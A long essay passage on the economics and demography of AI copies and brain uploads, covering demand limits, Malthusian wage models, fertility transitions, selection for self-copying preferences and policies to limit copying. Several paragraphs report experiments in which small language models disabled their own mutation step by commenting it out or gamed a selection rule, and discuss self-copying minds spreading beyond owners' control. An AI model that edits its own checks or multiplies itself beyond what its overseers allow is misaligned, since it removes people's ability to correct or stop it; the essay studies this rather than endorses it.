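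So a shortage of customers could limit the number of copies working as companions, while a shortage of chips limits the number working as programmers. The total number of copies depends on how much of the work is like companionship and how much is like programming.

### What could satisfy demand

Human attention sets the most definite limit on demand. If everyone on Earth talked to one copy for all 16 of their waking hours, about 5.3 billion copies would be active at an average moment, writing 187 billion tokens a second. If the capacity of GB200s, GB300s and their successors kept growing 3.4-fold a year from its level at the end of 2025, it could meet even this unrealistically high demand by late 2027 with short conversations and by late 2030 with very long ones. Growth will probably slow before 2030, but there is still a limit to how much hardware can be used for copies that each need one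 person's attention.

Many tasks also need to be done only once. When a copy has translated a book or written a program, anyone can duplicate the result for free, and a second copy that does the same job adds nothing. A copy can also put others out of work. If a company has a thousand copies processing invoices and one of them writes ordinary software to do it, the company can stop running all thousand.

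Work that needs a body can use only as many copies as there are robots, and humanoid robots are still so rare that the chips could run far more copies than this work can use.

Demand may also level off because a model is good enough. Price cuts then might not lead to the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource when it gets cheaper to use that total consumption or spending rises. Ramp, which handles spending for tens of thousands of American companies, saw their spending on tokens jump 42% in July 2026 and then rise only 1.5% over the next two months combined. Its co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks much of the work that companies give to AI doesn't need a smarter model, so further price cuts bring in little new use. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky 2026) makes a similar argument from the service OpenRouter, where spending has gone flat and demand supposedly barely responds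 to lower prices. Those two findings are hard to reconcile, because if prices fall and spending stays flat, people must be using proportionately more tokens. Either demand responds quite strongly to price or something else is raising it.

A few slow months in the autumn are weak evidence that companies have all the AI they want, and other figures make a lasting slowdown look doubtful. In mid-November, companies on Ramp used 27% more tokens than a month earlier and spent 12% more. If token use kept growing at that rate, it would grow about 18-fold in a year, much faster than supply. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that over a longer period, token use on Ramp grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, while Anthropic's sales grew 13.6-fold.

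### What might never be satisfied

Research has no obvious stopping point, since answers tend to raise new questions. Shiller suggests that mathematics and biochemistry could absorb practically unlimited compute, and assumes that a virtual researcher would do ten years of thinking in a calendar year. The suggestion is more convincing for mathematics than for biochemistry, because mathematicians don't need laboratories. In fields that depend on experiments, extra researchers eventually have to wait for results.

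Simulated worlds don't need human attention either, because their inhabitants could live and work among themselves. Shiller thinks these inhabitants could become the largest group of digital minds. But they would usually earn nothing, so their number would depend on how much researchers, game companies and hobbyists were willing to spend.

Competition could be a stronger source of demand, because a company may need more copies simply because its rival has more. Suppose two equal firms compete for a $1 billion contract, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In Gordon Tullock's standard model, each firm spends a quarter of the prize, for a total of $500 million. If a copy costs $1,000 for the length of the contest, they run 500,000 copies. If the cost falls to $100, they run 5 million, and neither firm is any more likely to win. Lawsuits, advertising, financial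 trading and computer security are all partly contests of this kind. The value of the prize limits how much the firms spend, but the number of copies they run keeps rising as copies get cheaper.

### How much human work copies can do

Most of this demand depends on copies being able to finish the work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

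Copies that score 41.3% can't necessarily replace 41.3% of freelancers, because the client can't tell in advance which projects will succeed and somebody has to check them all. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $100. A client who tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails pays $472 on average at the new success rate, but would have paid $705 at the old one. In this example, trying the AI first saves money once the success rate passes 20%. Demand can therefore jump when models pass such a threshold, even if their abilities improve smoothly. The index also covers only projects that a freelancer can do remotely, which leaves out physical work and jobs that depend on knowing an employer well.

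Chip rents also indicate how far copies replace employees. By the earlier median estimate, one H100 does the work of 15 people. If it could replace 15 employees who cost $50,000 a year each, employers would bid its rent up towards $86 an hour. In October it rented for $2.74 an hour, or about $1,600 a year per digital worker. Either an additional copy does little of what employers pay people for, or it needs far more computing than the median estimate assumes. At the low end of that estimate, an H100 does the work of only 0.8 people, so the rent is about $29,000 a year per worker, which is close to an ordinary wage.

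If the median estimate is about right, demand will grow a great deal more, because employers would pay many times today's rents for copies that could do whole jobs. The success rate on freelance projects rose about 16-fold in roughly a year, while the capacity to run copies grew 3.4- to 4.6-fold. Unless progress on such work stalls, hardware is likely to remain a tighter limit than demand for the next few years, even if demand for some uses runs out.

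## Pre-industrial human populations as a model

If copies multiply until they earn little more than they cost to run, they will follow a pattern that the economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798 for people living off a fixed amount of land. Economists have since compared his theory with historical records, which give some idea of how accurate it is and how long the process takes.

### The model in two equations

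The first equation describes how wages fall as the population grows:

*ln w = a − α × ln N*

*w* is the wage, *N* is the population and *a* stands for technology. The exponent α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. If it is 0.5, a 1% larger population lowers the wage by about 0.5%. (α and β have different meanings here from those in Hanson's growth model.)

In the second equation, the population grows when wages are above the subsistence level, *wₛ*, and shrinks when they are below it:

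*growth rate of N = β × (ln w − ln wₛ)*

Suppose a better plough raises wages by 20% at any given population. People now earn more than subsistence, so the population grows until wages have fallen back to *wₛ*. With α at 0.5, the population ends up 44% larger, with the same standard of living as before.

The return takes time. If wages are above subsistence by a gap of *x* (measured in logarithms), the population grows at a rate of β*x*, which lowers ln *w* by αβ*x* a year. The gap therefore shrinks at a constant rate, with a half-life of

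*ln 2 ÷ (α × β)*

If technology improves steadily, wages settle above subsistence because the population is always catching up. When *a* rises by μ a year, wages settle at *e*^(μ ÷ αβ) times subsistence. The table compares a typical value of β for humans with a plausible one for copies, with α at 0.5 for both.

| | People, β = 0.01 a year | Copies, β = 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth at twice subsistence | 0.7% a year | doubles every year |
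| Half-life of a wage gain | 140 years | 1.4 years |
| Wages above subsistence if technology improves 0.3% a year | 82% | 0.6% |
| Technology growth that keeps wages at twice subsistence | 0.35% a year | 41% a year |

A β of 1 is not extreme for copies, since the world's capacity to run a fixed AI model has recently grown 3.4-fold a year.

### Technology and crowding before 1500

If the model is right, countries with better technology should have had larger populations but not higher incomes per person. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. It used the number of years since a country's people took up farming as a proxy for technology, because early farmers had longer to develop writing, metalworking and cities. It also measured how suitable each country's land was for crops, and controlled for latitude, access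 to water and differences between continents.

The income estimates for 1500 covered only 31 countries. Among these, 1% more years of farming was associated with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income. Land that was 1% more productive was associated with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few countries, 1% more years of farming could still have raised income by as much as 0.4%, but it probably raised income less than it raised density.

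Early farming and dense populations might also have had a common cause. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the number of local wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate to predict when farming began. In the 96 countries with suitable data, this method gave a larger estimate of the effect of earlier farming on population density.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane objects that nobody knows most of these population figures. He explains that they come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who often guessed a population from the number of people they thought that kind of economy could support. For Afghanistan before 1900, they assumed half the population of Iran. Ashraf and Galor also divided some of the atlas's regions into modern countries by giving each country in a region the same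 population density, so many of their country figures are not independent evidence.

Random errors in the population figures would not by themselves create a link between early farming and population density. But if McEvedy and Jones assumed that advanced farming societies were densely populated, the link is partly a product of that assumption.

### English wages after the Black Death

England has much better records. Plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved its population between 1300 and 1450. Wages rose as workers became scarce, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630, wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, according to *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021). The paper estimates that productivity did not grow before 1600.

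Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α was 0.70, based on the changes in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s. At that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62%. Day wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, so the loss of people does not obviously explain the whole increase. Part of the rise may have come from survivors working fewer days, which made labour even scarcer. After allowing for this, Bouscasse and colleagues find that yearly incomes rose by 70%.

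Gregory Clark has long argued that pre-industrial England was Malthusian. In *The long march of history* (2007), he traces farm wages from 1209 to 1869 and finds that the economy barely changed between 1250 and 1600 except through changes in population size. In *Malthus, wages, and preindustrial growth*, Clark, Cummins and Smith find that day wages in Europe were as high in the Middle Ages as in 1800.

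But day wages can be misleading if the number of working days changes. In *Clark's Malthus delusion*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018) estimate that the English working year ranged from perhaps 165 days after the Black Death to more than 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Clark assumes 300 days throughout. Rather than relying on wages, Broadberry and colleagues add up what the economy produced, and find that output per person grew 0.17% a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to double it.

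In *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark replies that Broadberry and colleagues' figures require farm output to have grown fourfold by 1870, which he considers far too much. He also tests whether farms in 1300 would have had enough harvest work for everyone if those figures were right. Broadberry and colleagues answer that Clark's own estimates imply at least 18 million acres under the plough in 1290, compared with fewer than 14 million acres of arable land in England in 1871. That is hard to believe because the country also needed pasture for its plough animals and more than 10 million sheep.

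Slow growth in incomes is still consistent with the model. As the table shows, technology that improves by 0.35% a year would eventually double wages, but the change would take centuries.

The evidence shows that the feedback was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that β was about 0.003 a year if working days were constant and 0.009 if they varied. The lower estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. The half-life of a change in population or wages was 354 years in the first case and 116 in the second, and two earlier studies of England found 107 and 431 years. With feedback this slow, modest technical progress can keep incomes well above subsistence for centuries. This could explain long periods of prosperity such as those of Song China and the Dutch golden age, which critics often cite against Malthus.

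### More people, more inventions

So far, the model has taken technology as given. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, instead assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something useful. Everyone can use each invention, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves. Better technology supports more people, so a larger population should also grow faster.

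Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Over 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.5 percentage points higher, and population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The pattern broke down only recently, as richer people had fewer children.

These estimates also come mostly from McEvedy and Jones. Guinnane notes that they wanted early world population to follow a smooth exponential curve. But an exponential curve has a constant growth rate, so their smoothing would have hidden the acceleration that Kremer found.

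Kremer's other evidence comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated several regions. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the others.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |

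The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerangs and spear-throwers of mainland Australia. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. The probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 24. This is only suggestive, since the regions also differed in climate and in the wild species people could domesticate.

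If copies do research, more of them could similarly speed up improvements in chips and software, which would allow still more copies to run. But faster invention would not necessarily make each copy richer. In Kremer's simplest model, income per person never rises, because the population grows as soon as technology can support more people.

### From farmers to copies

Each part of the Malthusian model has a counterpart for digital minds.

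| In the model | Farming societies | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce resource | Land | Hardware and energy |
| Wage | What another worker earns | What another copy earns |
| Subsistence | Food, clothing and shelter | Running cost |
| How numbers grow | Births, then years of raising and training | Starting more copies |
| How numbers fall | Famine, disease and later marriage | Switching copies off or starting fewer |
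| Who gains from crowding | Landowners | Owners of chips and power plants |

Unlike a person who dies in a famine, a copy that has been switched off can be restarted when wages recover, as long as its owner has kept the file. A copy that can't pay for full speed may also be able to run more slowly on less hardware.

The Black Death killed people but left the land intact, and England needed centuries to replace them. If a software fault ended half of all running copies but left the chips undamaged, owners could start replacements within hours, and wages would barely have time to rise. If a disaster destroyed half the chips, the number of copies would recover only as fast as factories could replace the chips. So β for copies depends mainly on how quickly industry adds hardware. England's long half-lives reflect how slowly people reproduce, so they give no reason to expect copies to keep high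 wages for long.

### Where the comparison fails

A farmer's need for food stays about the same when technology improves, but a copy's running cost falls. This makes the Malthusian result harsher for people who compete with copies for work, because the level that wages fall towards is also falling. Suppose running cost halves every two years, α is 0.5, β is 1 and nothing else improves. The number of copies then settles into doubling every year, while their wage stays at twice the running cost and therefore halves every two years, as in Hanson's growth model.

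Hardware also differs from land because factories can make more of it. If hardware and other equipment grow along with the number of copies, crowding lowers wages much less, so α is smaller. Something similar happened in England when coal replaced firewood and animals as the main source of energy. Coal supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92% in 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860 as production came to depend less on land.

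If land and minerals were the only fixed inputs, α for copies might be near 0.05, roughly the share of income that goes to natural resources today. With β at 1, the half-life of a wage gain would then be 14 years instead of 1.4. Producing more hardware slows the return to subsistence but does not prevent it unless technology keeps improving quickly.

The third difference is that an owner may be able to choose how many copies exist. No single farmer in medieval England could raise wages by having fewer children, but a company that controlled every copy with a particular skill could raise those copies' wages by running fewer of them. If α were 0.5, the company would make the most profit when copies earned twice their running cost, and it would run a quarter as many copies as competing owners would. The Malthusian model therefore fits copies best when many owners compete, or when copies can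 pay for their own hardware and decide for themselves whether to reproduce.

### Hanson's growth-rate rule

In a message to an online discussion list, Hanson (1999) argued that incomes fall towards subsistence when the population can grow faster than the economy, and can keep rising otherwise.

Hanson estimates that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years. If couples raised three surviving children and a generation lasted 25 years, the population would double every 43 years, so population growth could easily use up any economic gains. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years, which Hanson considers faster than people can produce highly trained children. Uploads could copy themselves faster than the economy could grow, even if it doubled every year, so he predicts a return to Malthusian conditions.

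Income per head necessarily falls when the population grows faster than total income. Hanson's rule also assumes that a population that can grow this fast will do so, which is debatable. Even the industrial era is a doubtful case for the rule. With families as large as the Hutterites' and no child deaths, a population could double about every twelve years, slightly faster than the economy. Incomes rose partly because most people had far fewer children.

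Hanson also argued that once copying is fast enough, making it faster hardly affects wages. When the writer Damien Broderick suggested that an upload might need anything from an expensive supercomputer to a brain the size of a grain of sand, Hanson (1998) replied that this would change the size of the hardware and the initial population, but not the prediction of subsistence wages. The two equations support this. If technology improves 0.3% a year and α is 0.5, raising β from 1 to 10 only lowers wages from 0.6% to 0.06% above subsistence.

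Caplan disputed Hanson's longer-run prediction on Econlib (2009). Hanson had written that median world income was about five times subsistence but would eventually have to fall, because growth cannot continue at familiar rates for another ten thousand years. Caplan replied that economics is about value, not matter, and that everyone could rule a simulated utopia even if atoms became very scarce. Several readers pointed out that simulations need computers, so the computers' owners would have to choose between running more minds and giving each mind a richer world. The economist Tyler Cowen added that Hanson would probably say virtual people are the easiest thing to produce. Caplan's utopias are therefore possible only if something keeps the number of minds well below what the hardware could run.

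## Whether copyable minds would have a demographic transition

The Malthusian model assumes that people have more surviving children as they get richer. Over the past two centuries, the opposite has happened in one country after another. If digital minds also came to want fewer copies as they prospered, their numbers could level off long before the hardware ran out, and each could stay rich.

### The human transition so far

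The demographic transition is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. In the usual account, deaths fall first. A country with 40 births and 40 deaths a year per 1,000 people has a steady population. If deaths drop to 15 while births stay at 40, the population grows 2.5% a year and doubles in 28 years. The growth ends only when births fall too.

Most of the world is far along in this transition. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), women worldwide had an average of about five children in the 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024. If few people die young and nobody migrates, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay the same size in the long run. More than two-thirds of all people live in countries below this replacement level. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, the average is below one.

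The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Nearly four-fifths of the projected increase up to 2054 will come from past growth, which has left the world with many young people who have yet to start families. A population of copies has no generation of children waiting to grow up, so its growth could stop as soon as the copying stopped.

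Fertility has fallen faster than forecasters expected. A decade ago, the UN thought global fertility would fall to the replacement level in 2073, and it now expects this by 2050. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that it has probably happened already. They put the population peak in 2056, three decades before the UN does, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They don't insist on the exact year fertility fell below replacement. The estimates differ by a few hundredths of a child per woman, which may be less than the error in the statistics (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*).

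Nobody has seen where birth rates settle, although the word "transition" suggests that they settle at a new level. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied 236 countries and found that local trends are pushing fertility down in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any. They also see no economic mechanism that would bring fertility back to 2.1 children per woman.

### Which causes would apply to copies

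One explanation for falling birth rates is that fewer children die. If half of all children die before adulthood, parents who want two surviving children need about four births, and when the deaths stop they need only two. This reduces births without reducing the number of children who grow up, so it can't explain why families have become too small to replace themselves. The order of events is also disputed. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* finds that family size changed before mortality did there, while several other historical datasets show the reverse.

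A population of copies has no surplus births to cut, because owners don't need to run spare copies in case some fail. They can start a replacement from a saved file within hours.

A second explanation is that raising children takes time. Suppose raising a child takes a parent the equivalent of two years of full-time work. A parent who earns $50,000 a year gives up $100,000, and one who earns $100,000 gives up $200,000, so higher pay makes a child no easier to afford. Making a copy takes almost none of the original's time. The hardware for the lawyer's copy in Hanson's example costs the same whatever she earns, so if her wage doubles, a copy costs half as much relative to her income, and she has more reason to make one. The copy can also repay the loan for its hardware out of its own earnings, whereas human parents usually pay for a child themselves.

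Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick broaden the cost argument, suspecting that a society built around large organizations and formal credentials raises the cost of a third child and lowers the cost of having none. Because children come in whole numbers, a small change in costs can have a large effect. If half of all women have one child fewer, the average number of children per woman drops from 1.8 to 1.3. But credentials matter to parents because each child has to earn them from the beginning, whereas a copy of a qualified lawyer already knows the law.

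Economists also point to a choice between more children and better-educated ones. As jobs came to require more schooling, many parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that in Sweden the descendants of small families had a higher social position, but there were fewer of them.

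Copying largely removes the choice between having more descendants and training each one well. Once somebody has paid to train one mind, every copy has the training for free, so expensive training is a reason to make more copies. Wealth still has to be divided. An upload with $1 million can give a lot to one copy or a little to each of ten. Hanson expects the most-copied uploads to be individually poorer, and compares them to parents who would rather have children than a life of leisure.

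That leaves changes in what people want. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider social norms, smartphones and house prices, three popular explanations for the recent fertility decline. They think smartphones mostly speed up the decline, and that expensive housing has mixed effects because it makes owners richer and renters poorer. They settle on norms "more by elimination than by conviction".

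Norms could restrain copying too. An upload would start with the opinions of the person whose brain was scanned, and might find the idea of a thousand copies of herself distasteful or not want them competing for her job. Hanson thinks it is hard to predict whether uploads would value copies more or less than people value children. The two desires may be largely unrelated. He expects the desire for children to be one of the hardest values to change in uploads, but early technology probably couldn't create a child's mind, and copying an adult might not satisfy the desire.

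### Whether a preference for few copies would last

Hanson described two ways in which a population explosion of uploads could end. It could reach a limit of values, where almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. A demographic transition would be a limit of this kind. It could also reach a limit of subsistence, where any lower standard of living would reduce copies' productivity so much that they couldn't earn enough to pay for it.

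Hanson thought present human values would produce such a limit if they stayed fixed, since few people with useful skills would agree to work for subsistence pay. He didn't expect them to stay fixed, because the few uploads who would agree could make copies with the same attitude, and those copies would make more.

Suppose 0.1% of minds double their number every year and the rest never copy themselves. Suppose also that no mind switches groups or dies, and that there is enough hardware to run them all.

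| Year | Copiers' share of all minds | Total population (start = 1) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.03 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 2.02 | 51% |
| 15 | 97% | 34 | 97% |

For the first five years, the population would look as if it had finished its demographic transition. Ten years later, it would be nearly doubling every year. So a period of slow growth is weak evidence that a population of copyable minds has stabilized, unless somebody has checked that it contains no minds that copy themselves.

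If copiers start as a share *p* of the population, the time until they make up half of it is

*log₂ ((1 − p) ÷ p) × their doubling time*

If only one mind in a million were a copier, copiers would make up half the population in 20 years. If they were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, it would take only 10 years longer.

The same process could happen among people, but slowly. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) have long doubled about every two decades. At that pace, a group that began as 0.1% of an otherwise constant population would need 200 years to reach half. Hanson expects groups like these to overtake today's dominant culture within a few centuries.

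The example also assumes that the supply of hardware keeps up with the population. If that supply stopped growing, copiers could multiply only by taking over hardware that other minds were using. A mind that rented its hardware would have to match the copiers' bids to keep it, while one that owned its hardware could refuse to sell. Minds that didn't want copies could therefore survive by owning their hardware, but they couldn't limit the total population as long as there was still hardware to buy.

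Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled an economy in which natural selection acts on what people want, including how much they like to work and save. In the long run, everyone has the preferences that best promote reproduction with the resources available, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. These people act as if the welfare of future generations counted as much as their own. The economist Jason Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving* that a harsh environment in this model favours people who save more, and so leads to a smaller population with more capital per head.

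Hanson similarly expected uploads who copied themselves too little or too much to lose out. Those who were too reluctant to copy themselves would own a shrinking share of total wealth. Those who copied themselves just because they liked having copies would become numerous for a while, but then fall behind because many of the copies wouldn't earn back their cost. Selection would favour whatever brought a family of copies the highest long-term return, whether that was more copies, more training or more rest. Spending that did nothing for productivity would gradually disappear, which would also speed up growth because uploads could reinvest more of what they produced.

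Lenders could make the change faster than blind selection would. Capable uploads who will work hard for little pay are the most likely to repay a loan, so lenders would look for them and fund their copies first.

### What human families show about inheritance

Selection can undo the human demographic transition only if people from larger families tend to have more children themselves, and that tendency is weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early data on the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after allowing for social background, the link was half as strong for the generation of the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s.

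Weak inheritance can still add up over generations. Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added it to the UN's projections using the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict the results of selection:

*change per generation = heritability × selection differential*

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. The selection differential measures how far the parents of the next generation differ from the average. Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three. The average is two, but three-quarters of the children have a mother with three, so the average across all the children's mothers is 2.5. The selection differential is therefore 0.5, and with a heritability of 0.3, the next generation of women would have 0.15 more children on average.

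Collins and Page assumed a heritability of fertility of 0.3 and generations of 30 years. In their projection, world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100 instead of 1.82, according to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* says the calculation depends on strong assumptions but makes such a rebound highly plausible.

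The evidence so far doesn't support the projection very well. If fertility were as strongly inherited as Collins and Page assume, it should already have been rising in countries that completed the transition long ago, but over the past half-century it generally hasn't.

Other demographers have shown that inheritance does not guarantee lasting growth. If every couple in a community has four surviving children, there are twice as many children as parents. But if only 40% of those children keep their parents' way of life, the community's next generation is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as large as the last, and the community shrinks. Fertility within the community may also fall, as it has nearly everywhere else. A co-author of the 2019 paper replied to Hanson on Overcoming Bias that heritability works against population decline, but accepted that it might not bring fertility back above replacement.

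*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Kolk and colleagues, 2014) describes models in which low fertility can either last or die out. In these models, 80% of people start with an inherited preference for small families, and people can also adopt small families by imitating others. If children inherit their parents' preferences very reliably, the preference for large families always prevails eventually. Low fertility can last only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing and attracting people.

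Exact copies resemble their originals far more than children resemble their parents, so copyable minds are closer to the case in which large families come to dominate. If the mothers in the breeder's example were uploads, with a heritability of 1 and a year between generations, the average would rise by 0.5 a year instead of 0.15 every 30 years. This is 100 times as fast, but it could last only until the variation ran out.

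The argument about people leaving their community also applies to copies, but copies would more easily meet the condition for continued growth. A group of copiers that doubles every year keeps growing as long as more than half of its members still want to copy themselves a year later. Each new copy starts with the original's attitude toward copying, so the group would stop growing only if about half of all copies changed their minds within a year.

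### Why exact copying runs out of variation

Selection can only change the mix of minds that already exist. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. In the table, the growth rate rises fastest around year 10, when about half of the minds are copiers. Once nearly all are copiers, there is almost no variance left and the growth rate levels off. The population would then double every year, but it would never double every month unless something created a mind that wanted to copy itself faster.

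Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied this problem with tiny language models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Copying a model's weights produces a perfect replica, so it creates no new variation for selection to act on. Hintze therefore had each model reproduce by writing out a short program that serves as its genome. Running the program trains a new model to write out the same program. Because each model generates characters partly at random, it sometimes gets one wrong, and its offspring inherit the error unless it breaks the program.

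In one experiment, Hintze started with a deliberately bad copier, which reproduced its genome exactly only about 5.5% of the time. A hundred models each received the same amount of computing for training themselves and producing offspring. Most copying errors were harmful, so more accurate models left more working offspring, and after 16 generations the rate of exact copying had risen to 92%. This accuracy reduced the variation that further evolution needed.

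In another experiment, models copied their own weights with a few random changes, and selection rewarded them for how well they caught or avoided falling blocks. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out, but in 12 of the 100, the models began writing two stray characters that turned the mutation instruction into a comment, which a computer ignores. They then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. The other survivors improved only slightly on the task, from 50% to an average of 57–60%.

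In an earlier run, Hintze let models become parents in proportion to how little computing they needed, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. This is an extreme case of what Hanson expected to happen to uploads who copy themselves too eagerly.

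These models are far too simple to have preferences about copying, so the experiments don't show which preferences a capable mind would have. They do show how strongly selection can favour exact copying. For uploads, this suggests that the original minds most willing to copy themselves would come to dominate the population, and that their descendants would stay about as willing. Hanson similarly thought that once the most extreme of the first uploads had become dominant, values could change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

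New variation could come from several sources. An emulation changes as it learns, and later copies of it inherit those changes. Hintze suggests but didn't test a similar method for language models, which would copy a model's weights and then train the copy further on text that it inherits and alters. Hanson mentions a more sinister possibility, in which somebody subjects uploads to drug-like changes or even torture, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it works. He doesn't advocate this and suspects that ordinary human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

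Teaching a new model from scratch would also create variation, but it takes a lot of compute and loses much of the parent's ability. Hintze had a language model with 600 million parameters train a successor on its own output, which took about two days on an advanced chip. The successor kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on a set of benchmarks.

### What could hold a population steady

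Exact copying can also protect a population plateau. Suppose a company trains a model that has no wish to multiply and runs a billion copies of it. None of the copies wants to multiply, so selection cannot favour those that do. The company can maintain this by using the same file, whereas human societies, according to Kolk and colleagues, would have to keep inventing reasons to have small families. One reader of Hanson's blog argued that people who can decide the rights of digital minds will probably also be able to decide quite precisely what those minds want.

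Even rare exceptions could end such a plateau. If further training turned one mind in a billion into a copier, and its copies doubled every month, they would make up half of the population in two and a half years, provided they could get the hardware. They would still be only about one in a thousand after 20 months, which would leave time to stop them if somebody was looking for them and could switch them off.

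Indifferent minds would also multiply whenever their owners wanted them to. Owners already decide how many copies of today's AI models to run based on profit. The number of copies can level off without any change in the minds' preferences, because an owner stops adding copies when the next one wouldn't earn its cost. Human populations level off very differently, since many people in rich countries stop at one or two children although they could feed several more. Competing owners would stop only when an extra copy would barely pay for itself, which is also where the Malthusian model ends up.

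The population could level off with copies still well paid only if owners limited how many they made. An owner who has the only copies with a particular skill has reason to do this. Hanson thought that some families of uploads would also limit copying, by deciding centrally how many copies to make so that no single copy was free to make more.

Selection could still act on the owners. A company that spends its profits on more chips and copies will outgrow one that pays them out to shareholders, much as minds that are eager to copy themselves outgrow reluctant ones. But there are far fewer owners than minds, so they vary less, and it is easier for them to reach an agreement or for a government to limit them all.

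Hanson would consider such control a mistake. He thinks human culture is drifting in a way that leads to population decline, and that free competition among digital minds could restart healthy cultural evolution. But he sees a serious risk that people won't allow this competition, either because they want digital minds to stay obedient or because they want to limit all reproduction. So although he has argued for a population explosion since 1994, he doesn't consider it inevitable.

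Emulations that could decide for themselves whether to copy themselves would be the hardest population to keep stable, because they would start with the full range of human opinion about whether a hard life is worth living. AI models are easier to keep at a fixed number as long as a few companies own them and have a reason to stop copying them.

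## Laws, taxes and owners' decisions that could limit copying

The company that owns a model, a user who has downloaded it, the mind itself or a government can decide whether to run another copy. In late 2026, companies mostly control the number of copies, though indirectly. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic chooses how much computing power to buy, how much to keep for research, what to charge and how much each customer may use. Customers then start as many sessions as the prices and quotas allow. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that AI companies are charging low prices for now in order to grow quickly. If so, customers are running more copies than they would if the companies set prices to maximize their current profits.

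The developer of an open model such as Kimi K2.6 gives up most of this control. Anyone with the weights and enough memory can run the model, which fits on seven H100s. A licence can set conditions, but the developer can't see copies on other people's machines or switch them off.

AI agents can also start more agents while they work, faster than anyone could approve each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes that the organization deploying an agent set a copying policy in advance, at least as strict as the law requires. Each copy would need its own entry in a register, and banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered copies. This would do little to limit copies that never deal with such businesses, such as those that only write code for their owner.

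Letting a mind decide for itself whether to be copied isn't much of a safeguard either. Bostrom and Shulman warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that one unusually compliant mind could consent to copying itself so many times that its copies form an enormous exploited underclass. They think governments will have to regulate AI reproduction, partly because companies and states may not care about the minds they create the way parents care about their children.

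No government appears to limit how many copies of a model its owner may run. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) said they knew of no government with a plan for digital minds and noted that the European Union's AI Act doesn't mention them. Existing rules, such as export controls on chips and local bans on data centres, affect the number of copies mainly by restricting hardware.

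### Bans and moratoriums

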